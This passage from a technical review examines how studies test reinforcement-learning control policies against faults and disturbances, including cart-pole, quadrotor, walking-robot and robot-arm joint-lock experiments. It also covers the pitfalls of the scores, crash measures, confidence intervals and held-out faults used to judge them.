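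Exploration makes the distinction even less clear. Klima and colleagues' agents took a random action 10% of the time during training, which produces data much like those from random replacement. Some ordinary algorithms, such as SARSA, learn the value of the behaviour they follow, including its random moves, so they can learn to avoid a cliff edge without an explicit model of faults.

Assuming an adversary in the learning rule is not always enough. Tessler and colleagues trained neural-network policies for simulated robots with and without the adversary's actions in the data. For their replacement model, the improvement disappeared when the data contained only the agent's own actions. This is plausibly because an agent using a neural network has to guess the value of bad actions it has rarely tried, while an agent in Klima and colleagues' small grids can try them all.

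Tessler and colleagues also swept the probability of random replacement across several simulated robots. Their robust policies beat the ordinary baseline in most tasks, often even without faults, but on the inverted pendulum the policy trained with replaced actions did worse than the baseline. They suggest that their settings, tuned on a one-legged hopping robot, may not have suited the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn to balance. Liu and colleagues got a better result on a pendulum with a different algorithm, so the two studies do not show that training against replaced actions generally helps with this task.

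### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applied the same mixture of policies to teams of agents trained without faults. The 18 tasks included robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power grids. The replacement policy was random, chosen to do the most immediate harm, or trained to do harm over time. It was given a weight of 0.1 when applied to every agent, or 0.2 when applied to a single agent. Each configuration had five training seeds.

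Policies that coped well with action faults did not reliably cope with observation faults or changed dynamics. Coping with small faults in all agents also did not predict coping with a larger fault in a single agent. A sweep over replaced actions is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of fault.

MADDPG tolerated action faults better than the other two algorithms. Li and colleagues attribute this to the random noise it adds to its actions throughout training. If so, even a policy trained in a fault-free simulator may tolerate faults partly because some of its actions during training were wrong.

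Tests with random faults can also greatly underestimate the harm in the worst case. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) tested policies that had learned from recorded data, partly by imitation. Instead of replacing motor commands, the faults scaled each one up or down by an amount that stayed fixed during each episode. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the policy for a simulated hopping robot scored 111.1 without faults, 62.9 with random scaling and 13.7 with scaling chosen to do harm. Both kinds of scaling changed commands by at most 30%.

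Further training with harmful scaling raised the last score to 83.5 but lowered the fault-free score to 84.3. The fault was always present in the tests, so these scores do not show how performance changes with fault probability. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) likewise moved from replacing actions to adding a limited error to them, which makes the strength of the error the natural quantity to vary.

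*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) tests a planner, which searches ahead before each move, in environments where the real fault probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and can differ from the one assumed in planning. Planners that allowed for only small errors in their model did better when the real probability matched or exceeded the assumed one, but their success rate dropped sharply in other cases. Planners that allowed for large errors were more consistent. A sweep of a policy or planner designed for one fault probability should therefore include values on both sides of it, and the plot should mark the assumed value.

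## Disturbance strength in cart-pole, quadrotor and running tasks

Raising the probability of a replaced action makes a fault more frequent, while a severity sweep makes it stronger, for example by increasing the force of a push or the error in a reading. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) reports a severity sweep on policies that balance a pole on a cart and keep the cart at the centre of its track. The tests used *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021), a simulator that can disturb observations, actions and the forces on the robot.

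The policies came from four algorithms:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) improves a policy in small updates and limits how far each one can change it.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) learns from stored experience and favours policies that keep their actions varied.
- RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) trains the agent against an adversary that learns to upset it.
- RAP does the same with a population of adversaries, so that the agent does not adapt to just one.

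Glossop and colleagues added no other disturbances in training, but the adversary in RARL tapped the pole and the one in RAP added noise to the actions. The tests with those disturbances are therefore zero-shot only for PPO and SAC.

The tests used five disturbances. White noise is a new random error at every time step. A step disturbance is a constant error that begins two time steps into the episode, and an impulse begins at the same point but lasts only two time steps. A sawtooth wave rises gradually, drops back at once and repeats, while a triangle wave rises and falls at the same rate.

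Each setting had 25 episodes of up to 250 steps, all from the same starting state. Every disturbance except white noise is also identical from episode to episode, so the 25 runs under such a disturbance differ only if the policy draws its actions at random. A single starting state can also make a decline look too sudden, because every run tends to fail at about the same force. Varied starts would spread the failures over a range of forces.

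### Results by place of entry

| Disturbance | Force on the pole | Actions | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Steady decline, all four alike | Small loss | Small loss |
| Step | Large loss even at low strength | PPO nearly ideal up to 5 N, SAC fails sooner | Steep drop, PPO best overall |
| Impulse | Sharp drop, PPO best | Sharp drop, RAP weakest | Almost no effect |
| Sawtooth | Low scores, little difference | PPO best, SAC among the weakest | Quick drop to zero |
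| Triangle | Slightly worse than sawtooth | Slightly worse than sawtooth | Drop to zero even sooner |

Glossop and colleagues concluded that the policies withstood disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or forces on the pole, and that RARL and RAP had no consistent advantage over the ordinary algorithms.

The impulse in the observations did little harm even at very high values. One plausible reason is that the policy can apply only a limited force. A huge false reading that lasts two steps can cause at most two steps of full force in the wrong direction, whereas an impulse in the action is not bound by that limit.

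Small differences between the algorithms are less reliable. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) is an earlier account of largely the same experiments. RARL did best under white noise in the actions in that account, but RAP did best in the later paper. The two accounts also differ on whether RARL withstood impulses in the actions as well as PPO and SAC did.

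### Newtons, metres and radians

The conclusion that policies withstand disturbed actions best depends on how the strengths of different disturbances compare. An action disturbance is a force on the cart, in newtons, while an observation disturbance adds errors in metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second. Glossop and colleagues chose each range separately, aiming to run from levels most policies could handle to levels where all of them failed. A curve's position along its axis therefore depends partly on the chosen range, and strengths on different axes have no fixed relation to each other.

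Even disturbances that are both measured in newtons can differ greatly in their effect, depending on where the force acts. The disturbance to the dynamics was a tap at the top of the pole. For an upright pole of mass m on a frictionless cart of mass M, the equations of motion imply that a sideways force at the top initially tips the pole 2M/m + 1 times as fast as the same force on the cart. The default cart is ten times as heavy as the pole, so the ratio is 21. The study's supplement instead describes the tap as acting on the middle of the pole, where the ratio is M/m, or 10.

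In one of the supplement's tests, action noise with a scale of 3 N raised PPO's error only from 0.22 to 0.26, while taps drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 N raised it to 20.1. The taps were much weaker in newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.58 N, but their initial effect on the pole was equivalent to that of about 5.8 N on the cart, roughly twice the action noise. Part of the apparent tolerance of action faults therefore comes from comparing the disturbances in newtons.

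The shape of a disturbance also matters. Over 25 steps, a constant push of 1 N adds up to 25 units of push, while white noise with a standard deviation of 1 N typically adds up to only about 5, because pushes in opposite directions largely cancel. A sawtooth that rises from zero to 1 N pushes in one direction with an average force of 0.5 N.

One way to put different faults on a common scale is to run a fixed reference controller through every sweep and divide each disturbance level by the level at which that controller fails half the time. The results then show how a policy compares with the reference for each kind of fault. Another way is to divide each level by the error or force expected in real use, which is better for decisions about a particular robot.

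### How the score treats a crash

At each step, Glossop and colleagues calculated a cost from the distance to the goal state and the size of the action, then converted it to a reward of exp(−cost), which lies between 0 and 1. They added up the rewards and divided by the number of steps in the episode:

score = (sum of step rewards) / (steps completed)

How to interpret this score depends on what happens after a crash. Yuan and colleagues describe a standard version of the task in which the episode stops once the pole leans too far. Glossop confirms that runs in these tests also ended before 250 steps if the agent failed early. The formula has no penalty for stopping, so the average excludes the steps that a crashed run never reached.

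| Run | Steps completed | Average reward per step | Score over completed steps | Score over 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays balanced | 250 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Recovers slowly | 250 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Crashes at step 50 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 |

The crashed run ties with the perfect one and beats the run that recovered. Dividing by the 250-step limit puts it last.

Glossop reports that SAC kept a slightly higher score than other agents under strong step disturbances in the action because it failed quickly, and attributes this to the smaller denominator in the average. But failing early also shrinks the sum of rewards, so the more exact reason is that the score leaves out the bad time steps that would have followed the crash. Under a sawtooth disturbance in the actions, by contrast, SAC scored among the lowest, although replays showed that it failed less often than RARL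 and RAP. Glossop explains that SAC took longer to stabilise, which lowered its average.

Dividing by the completed steps instead of by 250 can never lower the score, because rewards are never negative. A low score is therefore good evidence of poor control. The collapse under waves in the observations, for example, can't be an artefact of short runs. A high score is weaker evidence of good control, because the policy may have crashed while its average was still high.

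Dividing an episode's total reward by the time limit is better, but the score still combines how long the agent lasted with how well it performed. The score equals the share of the time limit completed multiplied by the average reward per completed step, so 0.19 can mean excellent control for 50 steps or bad control for 250. Reporting the two factors separately preserves this distinction.

A simulator can also keep the episode going after a crash. The cart-pole test in *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (2020) freezes a failed cart and pole in place until the time limit, so every episode has the same length and a crash affects the score at every remaining step. Stopping early is mainly useful in training. According to the documentation for imitation, a library for imitation learning, stopping early tends to speed up learning by removing states where the outcome is already certain.

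A crash count based only on the simulator's termination signal could miss carts that ran off the track, because those episodes may be recorded as truncated instead. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* lists both running out of time and a robot going out of bounds as examples of truncation.

### Counting deaths instead

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, measured crashes in a similar cart-pole task. Their algorithm, RLAC, combines reinforcement learning with a stability condition from control theory and trains against an adversary. They compared it with SAC, RARL and two conventional controllers that had a full model of the system.

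At step 100 of a 250-step episode, the simulator pushed the cart once, away from the centre. The push ranged from 80 to 120 in the simulator's units, or four to six times the strongest force the policy could apply. This ratio shows the severity more clearly than the raw number. RLAC and RARL were trained with disturbances, but only of 5 or below.

Han and colleagues measured the death rate, the share of episodes in which the pole fell after the push. RLAC had the lowest death rate at every push strength, while the other methods almost always failed. They chose this measure over total cost because a crash ends the episode early and so makes the total cost low.

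A second test varied the length of the pole and the mass of the cart. RLAC's death rate was zero for most combinations, but its total cost was slightly higher than that of SAC and RARL because its episodes lasted longer. Judged by total cost alone, SAC and RARL would have looked better even though they fell over more often.

How a crash affects the result depends on the measure:

| Measure | Effect of a crash at step 50 of 250 |
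|---|---|
| Sum of positive rewards | Loses the rewards from the last 200 steps |
| Sum of costs | Avoids the costs of the last 200 steps, so can look better |
| Average over completed steps | Leaves out the last 200 steps |
| Death rate | Counts one crash, whenever it happened |

The death rate doesn't measure how long the policy lasted or how well it recovered. Adding the average cost of surviving episodes helps, but that average can mislead because a policy that survives only the easiest episodes may have a lower cost than one that also survives the hard ones. Comparing costs only in episodes that both policies survived, from the same starting conditions, avoids this problem.

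### A standard deviation is not a confidence interval

Han and colleagues trained each algorithm with ten seeds and evaluated the policies over 500 episodes, though it is unclear from the wording whether that means 500 per policy or 500 split across all ten. Their plot shows the average death rate with a shaded band labelled a "1-SD confidence interval", but a standard deviation and a confidence interval are different quantities.

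A standard deviation describes how much the policies differ from one another, while a confidence interval describes how uncertain their average is. Suppose ten policies have an average death rate of 40%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A band of one standard deviation either side of the average runs from 20% to 60%. The standard error of the average is 20/√10, or 6.3 points, so the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 54%.

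With 40 policies instead of ten, the standard deviation would stay near 20 points, but the confidence interval would narrow to about 34% to 46%. Someone choosing an algorithm needs the confidence interval to judge whether its average is really better, while someone who will train and deploy a single policy needs the standard deviation, because that policy could be one of the bad ones. With ten policies, reading a standard-deviation band as a 95% confidence interval makes the average look less certain than it is.

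### The quadrotor

Glossop and colleagues also tested a simulated drone that moved in a vertical plane and followed a circle with a radius of half a metre. They left out SAC and added PPO with domain randomisation, which varies the robot's physical properties during training. They also added WCPG and RAAC, which optimise the average of the worst outcomes instead of all outcomes.

The sweeps varied the drone's mass, the noise in its motor commands (action noise) and an outside force resembling wind. PPO, RARL and RAP performed similarly, but RARL, which had trained against outside forces, handled them better than PPO, and RAP, which had trained against action noise, did better against that. Domain randomisation had worked best overall on the cart-pole but had no clear advantage on the drone except at low mass. RAAC did worse than WCPG on the cart-pole but better on the drone. A ranking from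 the cart-pole therefore does not reliably predict the ranking on a harder task.

The measure was the root-mean-square error from the target, so lower was better. When mass and action noise varied together, the error often fell as noise increased, especially for WCPG with a light drone. Noise might have helped, but flights that went wrong could also have ended early, before large errors built up. Crash counts would help distinguish the two explanations.

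### Does training with disturbances help?

Glossop and colleagues trained PPO and RAP at several levels of white noise and tested each policy at several levels to see whether training with noise helps. They plotted the results as heat maps, with training level on the vertical axis and test level on the horizontal. The row for zero training noise is an ordinary severity sweep. If training at a given noise level helped a policy handle that level, the best score in each column would be where the two levels match.

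Policies trained without noise did best almost everywhere. Training with noise in the forces on the pole gradually lowered scores, but helped slightly when the test noise was also high. Noise in the actions made little difference except at a few high levels, where scores dropped sharply. Noise in the observations during training reduced scores to nearly zero. Longer training on the noisy forces did not help PPO either. The researchers suggest that the policies could not learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

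Varying the cart-pole's physical properties worked much better. The table shows the root-mean-square error of PPO policies trained with increasingly wide ranges of pole length, pole mass and cart mass.

| Test | No variation | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default cart-pole | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Properties × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Properties × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
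| Noise in observations and actions | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Tapping force | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The medium range included the test values for pole length and cart mass, while the narrow range stopped just short of them, so the large improvement in the second row is not zero-shot. The last row is more impressive because none of these policies was trained with a tapping force.

The table also shows that, without variation in training, multiplying the properties by 8 caused less error than multiplying them by 1.5. This may be because a long pole falls slowly and a heavy cart is hard to move, so errors have less time to grow. In a sweep over physical properties, error can therefore rise and fall as the change gets larger, and the highest level may not be the worst case.

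RARL's results show that training against a strong adversary can increase an agent's error when there are no disturbances. At one setting of its adversary's strength, RARL had an error of 8.1 under taps of up to 1 N, compared with 20.1 for PPO, but its error without disturbances was 3.0, compared with 0.2 for PPO.

### HalfCheetah and the missing crash

More recent tests by Gu and colleagues suggest the opposite about training with noise. They used their Robust-Gymnasium benchmark to compare PPO policies under in-training disruption, where the noise is also present during learning, and zero-shot post-training disruption, where it is added only after training. In one of their plots, on false rewards, "post-training" instead means that the policies were trained with the disturbance and tested without it.

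Gu and colleagues tested agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to either the observations or the actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise increased, especially when the noise was added after training. In a separate walking task with safety limits, one algorithm did better with disturbances than without them. The difference from the cart-pole heat maps could come from the task, the noise levels or the score, so neither study shows whether training with noise helps in general.

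It is also hard to infer the shape of the decline from two noise levels when one is only 1.5 times the other. The HalfCheetah results come from three training seeds. The same noise level is a different test for observations than for actions. HalfCheetah's motor commands range from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.1 is a tenth of the largest command. Its observations mix joint angles with speeds, and an error of 0.1 is proportionally much larger for a small angle than for a high speed.

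In Gymnasium's HalfCheetah, an episode lasts 1,000 steps even if the runner lands on its back. The reward is its forward speed minus a small penalty for large motor commands. The fixed length avoids the problem of short episodes, but different behaviors can produce the same average return. If noise cuts the average from 5,000 to 2,500, the runner might be moving at half speed throughout, or running normally for 500 steps and then lying still. It might also be running normally in half of the episodes and making no progress in the other half.

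Only the first of these is a mild loss of performance, but all three give the same point on the curve. An experimenter can tell them apart by recording the runner's speed and body angle at every step and defining a crash in advance, such as 50 consecutive steps upside down. This would also provide a time to failure, which the standard task lacks.

### How often to disturb a running robot

Gu and colleagues found that both stronger and more frequent disturbances lowered reward on Ant, the four-legged robot. They tested strength with noise of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in the actions, and frequency with noise of 0.15 in the observations, so the sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly. They do not say whether the robots had also trained with these disturbances.

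A large language model also generated false observations based on the task, the current state and the reward. Attacks every 100 steps lowered reward more than attacks every 500. The language model's noise was limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, and it did more harm than random noise from the same range. This random noise is always positive and shifts readings by 0.5 on average, whereas the noise in the HalfCheetah tests was centred on zero.

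Unlike HalfCheetah, Ant normally ends an episode when the robot's body is too low or too high, and the agent earns a bonus for each step before that. Lower reward could therefore mean slower walking, earlier crashes or both.

A disturbance every 50 steps has the same average frequency as a 2% chance per step, but it is an easier test if faults compound. In a full 1,000-step episode, the regular schedule produces about 20 disturbances, each 50 steps apart. With a 2% chance per step, about 63% of the gaps between disturbances are shorter than 50 steps, and about 10% are five steps or less. A robot that needs ten steps to regain its balance could pass the regular test every time and still fall when the same disturbances arrive at random.

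## Failed joints and control surfaces, and what counts as an unseen fault

In *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control*, Okamoto, Kera and Kawamoto (2021) also used Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, to test lasting mechanical faults by weakening one of its legs for a whole episode. Most of their policies were trained with weakened legs, so the test faults were not entirely unseen. In most studies of failed joints and control surfaces, it is similarly difficult to decide what counts as unseen, because a test fault can resemble the training faults closely, loosely or not at all.

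### Weakened motors on a walking robot

Okamoto and colleagues multiplied the motor output of the damaged leg by a coefficient k, which is 1 for a healthy leg and 0 for a dead one. At the start of each training episode, the simulator picked a leg at random and drew k from a range. In the most successful method, the range started at 0 and moved up whenever the robot's average return beat its previous mark, so the robot practised with a dead leg first and healthier ones later. Other methods moved the range down from 1.5 (a leg stronger than normal), drew k evenly from 0 to 1.5 throughout, or used no faults.

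Each of the five training seeds was tested for 100 trials on a healthy robot and 100 trials with k drawn between 0 and 0.5. The paper gives the results only as charts. The method that started with dead legs earned the most reward and walked the furthest in both tests. Training with k drawn evenly did worse than training without faults, even when the robot was damaged.

One variant, which raised k on a fixed timetable, earned more reward than fault-free training but walked a shorter distance, so reward alone would have been misleading. Ant gives a bonus for staying upright, which lets a cautious policy score well without moving forward.

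In a severity sweep from k = 0 to k = 1, reward dropped under three of the methods as the leg got healthier. Okamoto and colleagues explain that the robots trained with these methods had not learned to walk, so they fell even when the leg was easy to move.

The successful method's result with damaged legs is not zero-shot, because its training started with dead legs and worked upwards through the same range of k. A test value such as 0.237 may never have come up in training, but the policy had practised with slightly weaker and slightly stronger legs and only had to interpolate between them. If a fault counted as seen only when its exact value had come up in training, almost every test on a continuous scale would be zero-shot.

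In a second experiment, Okamoto and colleagues did test new severities, training with k between 0.5 and 1.5 and testing with k between 0 and 0.5. Every method that trained with faults earned more reward than it had when its training included dead legs. Training on the worst faults was therefore unnecessary in this experiment, and it harmed some methods.

A single coefficient still describes only one way for a motor to wear out. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) gives each joint a continuous health value and points out that a worn joint may also respond slowly or work intermittently. An agent's success at a value of k it wasn't trained on is weak evidence that it can handle those faults.

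### Stuck and oscillating control surfaces

Kirk and colleagues rank the kinds of novelty by difficulty. Interpolation on an ordered scale, such as severity, is probably the easiest. New combinations of familiar categories come next, for example when a joint that only weakened during training now locks, as other joints did in training. Extrapolation beyond the trained range of a scale is harder, and extrapolation to an entirely new category is the hardest. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to cope with either kind of extrapolation, although the walking robot did cope with one of them.

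Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested both interpolation and a new kind of fault. Their policies flew a small simulated aircraft along a set path in wind. In training, the rudder or one of the two ailerons (the wing surfaces that roll the aircraft) could stick, from the start or from a random time. The stuck surface stayed at 0, a quarter or half of its maximum deflection, in either direction.

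Each test set had 1,000 episodes. In the first test, one surface stuck at a random time, and the possible deflections included an eighth and three eighths of the maximum, values not used in training. In the second, the failed surface oscillated for 1 to 10 seconds, jumping to a new position every 0.2 to 1 second, which the researchers call flutter.

The tests compared three policies, all of which received a description of the current fault. The results therefore measure control after a correct diagnosis, not the ability to notice a fault. One policy was a plain network that took the description as extra input. In the other two, FiLM and LoRA, a second network used the description to adjust the main network's internal computations. The table gives the distance from the path in metres.

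| Policy and failed surface | Mean error, stuck | Mean error, flutter | Average peak error, stuck | Average peak error, flutter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right aileron | 3.6 | 4.3 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| Plain, left aileron | 3.7 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 14.7 |
| Plain, rudder | 4.3 | 30.5 | 11.6 | 79.4 |
| FiLM, right aileron | 1.7 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 9.8 |
| FiLM, left aileron | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| FiLM, rudder | 2.6 | 7.7 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
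| LoRA, right aileron | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 6.9 |
| LoRA, left aileron | 2.1 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| LoRA, rudder | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 20.1 |

The averages for stuck surfaces cover nine deflections, five used in training and four not, so good averages alone would not show that the policies could interpolate. A plot of peak error against deflection gives better evidence. It is nearly flat, with no visible increase in error at the untrained values.

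The policies' performance differed under flutter, mainly when it affected the rudder. With rudder flutter, the plain network's mean error rose sevenfold, and its worst flight strayed 160 metres from the path, compared with 27 for FiLM and 30 for LoRA. Marquis and Farhood suggest that the plain network was weaker on the rudder partly because ailerons failed twice as often as the rudder in training, since the aircraft has two ailerons.

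The flutter test added movement and also widened the range of deflections. The surface moved up to a fifth of its maximum deflection either side of a central value, so it could reach 70% of the maximum, whereas training had stopped at 50%. If the positions were evenly spread, the surface spent about 15% of the flutter time beyond the trained range. Keeping every oscillation within that range would have isolated the effect of movement.

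The study also has no crash measure. Training episodes ended when the aircraft strayed 25 metres. The share of test flights that reached that limit would have shown whether the plain network's high average came from many bad flights or a few very bad ones.

### Holding out a whole joint

*CAPABLE* tests a robot arm on a joint that never failed in training. The base policy is OpenVLA-OFT, a model that learned by imitation to turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. It stays fixed, while reinforcement learning trains a second policy to add small corrections. The second policy gets no fault label. It compares each joint's recent movement with the commands. It uses the same network for all seven joints, so what it learns from one stalled joint can apply to another.

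Joints 0, 4, 5 and 6 could lock during training, while joint 2 locked only in the test. The researchers trained with three seeds. Within each seed, they used the same 300 episodes per cell (one task under one fault condition) for every method, so that lucky starting positions could not favor one method over another.

The score is task-balanced, meaning it averages over the faults within each task first and then over the 28 tasks. For example, if one task has three test faults with 90% success each and another has a single fault with 30%, the average of the four success rates is 75%. The task-balanced score is 60%, because the first task no longer counts three times.

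| Method | No fault | Seen joints locked | Unseen joint 2 locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy alone | 91.4% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| Redistribution without learning | 81.6% | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| Corrections from one shared history | 88.1% | 73.8% | 41.9% |
| *CAPABLE* | 90.8% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

The main comparison is with the third method, which has almost the same number of trainable parameters but feeds the histories of all joints into one network. Treating the joints separately gained 17.4 percentage points on the unseen joint, compared with a standard deviation between seeds of about 3 points for each method.

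CAPABLE's success rate fell from 86.7% to 59.3%, but a comparison with the second method suggests that this was not because the failed joints were new to it. The second method uses a fixed calculation to shift motion from unresponsive joints to the others. It never trained, so no joint is new to it, yet its success rate fell by 28 points, about as much as CAPABLE's.

Joint 2 is harder to do without than the other joints. The seen cells were also easier because the researchers kept only those where the base policy sometimes succeeded. For joint 2 they kept all 28 tasks, including the 16 where the base policy always failed. To measure the effect of novelty, an experimenter would compare two policies on the same locked joint, one trained with that lock and one trained without it.

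The researchers then repeated the exercise on eight tasks, holding out six joints in turn and training anew each time.

| Held-out joint | One shared history | *CAPABLE* | Joint used in earlier tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 76.7% | Yes |
| 1 | 39.4% | 56.2% | No |
| 2 | 46.6% | 69.3% | No |
| 3 | 39.6% | 63.6% | No |
| 4 | 44.7% | 88.1% | Yes |
| 5 | 29.3% | 48.2% | Yes |

CAPABLE did better on all six, so its advantage does not depend on the choice of joint 2.

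In the same work, the researchers also tested new kinds of fault on a new joint, joint 2. CAPABLE beat the shared-history method under extra damping, extra friction and locks that began late. It did slightly worse when the motor was weakened (62.3% against 64.1%) and clearly worse when the joint's range was restricted (48.2% against 54.7%). The researchers point out that the first group of faults suppresses motion much as a lock does, while a weakened motor still moves and a restricted joint behaves normally until it reaches its limit.

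A fault in a new joint can affect an agent quite differently from a new kind of fault. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained another correction method, J-PARC, on locks of five joints, leaving out joints 1 and 3. They added it to π0.5, a robot model of the same general type as OpenVLA-OFT, and tested it with greatly increased joint friction, a fault it had not trained on. At the highest friction, J-PARC raised success from 44.0% to 55.6% on joint 2 and from 60.5% to 69.2% on joint 0. On joint 1, success went from 34.0% to 32.2%. J-PARC's training on locks therefore helped with friction on joints it had trained with, but not on joint 1.

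### Keeping held-out faults out of tuning

A fault left out of the training episodes can still influence which policy researchers report. They usually train many versions of a policy, with different settings and at different stages of training (checkpoints), and report one. If they choose the version that does best on the held-out fault, they have used that fault to select the policy, and it no longer counts as unseen.

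Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on the held-out joint inflates the result through chance alone. Suppose five checkpoints are equally good, and their measured success on that joint varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the five scores will on average be about 3.5 points too high. If the checkpoints really differ, choosing the best one also fits the policy to the held-out fault, so the result is a less reliable guide to performance under the next unfamiliar fault.

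For the main test on joint 2, the CAPABLE researchers avoided this by choosing the tasks, settings and fault severities without looking at joint 2, and by evaluating every method after the same 1.4 million training steps. The six-joint exercise is less strict because the settings came from pilot runs on joints 0, 4, 5 and 6, so only joints 1, 2 and 3 were new in every respect. CAPABLE still led by an average of 21 points on those three, compared with 28 on the other three.

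The fixed-wing comparison is harder to judge. Under rudder flutter, the LoRA policies' average peak error ranged from 20 metres to over 150, depending on one size setting, and FiLM's was 19 or 44 metres, depending on the training setup. The plain network's was 79 metres, which is within the LoRA range. Marquis and Farhood present the top-performing policy of each type but do not say whether they used the flutter results to choose it. If they did, the comparison favours LoRA and FiLM, which had more versions to choose from.

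A safer design uses three groups of faults: one for training, one for choosing settings and checkpoints, and one that nobody looks at until the end. With seven joints, an experimenter could train on four, tune on one and test on two, then rotate the joints through the groups and tune again each time.

### When the fault starts

As in the blackout test on a simulated ground robot, some episodes may finish before a late fault begins. Let F be the share of episodes that succeed before the fault starts, and s the success rate among the rest. Overall success is then

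S = F + (1 − F)s

which gives s = (S − F) / (1 − F).

CAPABLE's late locks began at step 32, 64 or 96. The base policy succeeded in 24.8% of episodes with joint 2 locked from the start and in 50.4% with the late locks. If 34% of episodes had already succeeded when the lock began, the policy did no better in the remaining episodes than with a lock from the start. The paper does not report that share. The score could also be higher because the arm had finished the movements that needed joint 2, or because the joint locked at a more useful angle. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the policy generalises well to this "unseen" type of fault.

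The time of onset also affects errors averaged over a whole episode. If an aircraft is 2 metres off its path before a fault and 10 metres off afterwards, its mean error is 8.4 metres when the fault starts a fifth of the way through the episode and 3.6 metres when it starts four fifths of the way through. Scoring a fixed period after onset, as in the robot-hand tests, removes this effect.

A temporary fault can lower the success rate even after it ends. Jo and colleagues locked a joint for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy finish with a working arm. The policy succeeded less often after longer locks because the arm had moved further from the situations the policy had seen in training.

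### One fatal joint in a good average

Jo and colleagues also locked each joint for the whole episode, running 2,000 episodes per joint with one random seed. Without faults, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of episodes.

| Locked joint | π0.5 alone | With J-PARC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 72.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 86.9% | 91.2% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
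| Average | 48.4% | 55.2% |

The average rose by almost 7 points, although every episode with joint 1 locked still failed. Leaving out joints 1 and 3, as one of the paper's other comparisons does, raises J-PARC's average to 76.2%. A report should therefore give each joint its own row and give the worst joint's result beside the average.

A score of zero does not prove that the task is impossible. Jo and colleagues describe locks on joints 1 and 3 as often nearly infeasible, yet CAPABLE reached 56.2% and 63.6% on those joints without training on them. On joint 5, CAPABLE did worse, reaching 48.2% compared with 78.2% for OpenVLA-OFT without any correction in Jo and colleagues' tests. The two studies used different sets of tasks and may have simulated the locks differently, so even "joint 5 locked" on the same model of arm is not a standard test.

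### Weighting faults by how often they occur

A plain average treats every joint as equally likely to fail. Engineers have long weighted faults instead. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) defines criticality as a relative measure of a failure's consequences and its frequency. A numerical version, which IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* describes, uses the part's failure rate, the share of its failures that take a given form, and the length of the mission. A sweep can supply the consequences:

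expected failed tasks = failure rate × share of this type × operating time × chance that the fault ruins the task

The first three factors give the expected number of faults, so the fourth has to be measured per fault. If each fault affects one task, locking joint 1 ruins every task that π0.5 would otherwise have completed, while locking joint 5 ruins about 10% of them. Joint 5 would have to lock about ten times as often as joint 1 to cause as many failed tasks.

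Applying the same weights to the table of joints gives a forecast of average success under a lock. If joint 1 accounted for 40% of all locks and the other six joints for 10% each, average success would be 33.9% for π0.5 alone and 38.6% with J-PARC. The benefit of J-PARC would shrink from 6.8 points to 4.8, with no change in either policy.

Reliable weights are hard to find. In *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, Carlson (2004) found that control systems and effectors, the parts that act on the world, were the most common sources of physical failure, but these categories are too broad to show which joint of an arm will lock. Without better records, an experimenter can report results under several plausible sets of weights and check whether the ranking of the policies changes.

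Weighting by failed tasks also leaves out how bad each failure is. The Department of Defense defines severity by the worst potential outcome, including injury. An arm that stops short of a cup and one that swings into a person both fail the task, so crashes need a separate weighted total.

### What was unseen in each test

| Test | Faults in training | What was unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Okamoto and colleagues, dead-leg-first method, k from 0 to 0.5 | Weakened legs, with k rising from 0 | Only exact values of k |
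| Okamoto and colleagues, second experiment, k from 0 to 0.5 | Weakened or strengthened legs, k from 0.5 to 1.5 | More severe weakening |
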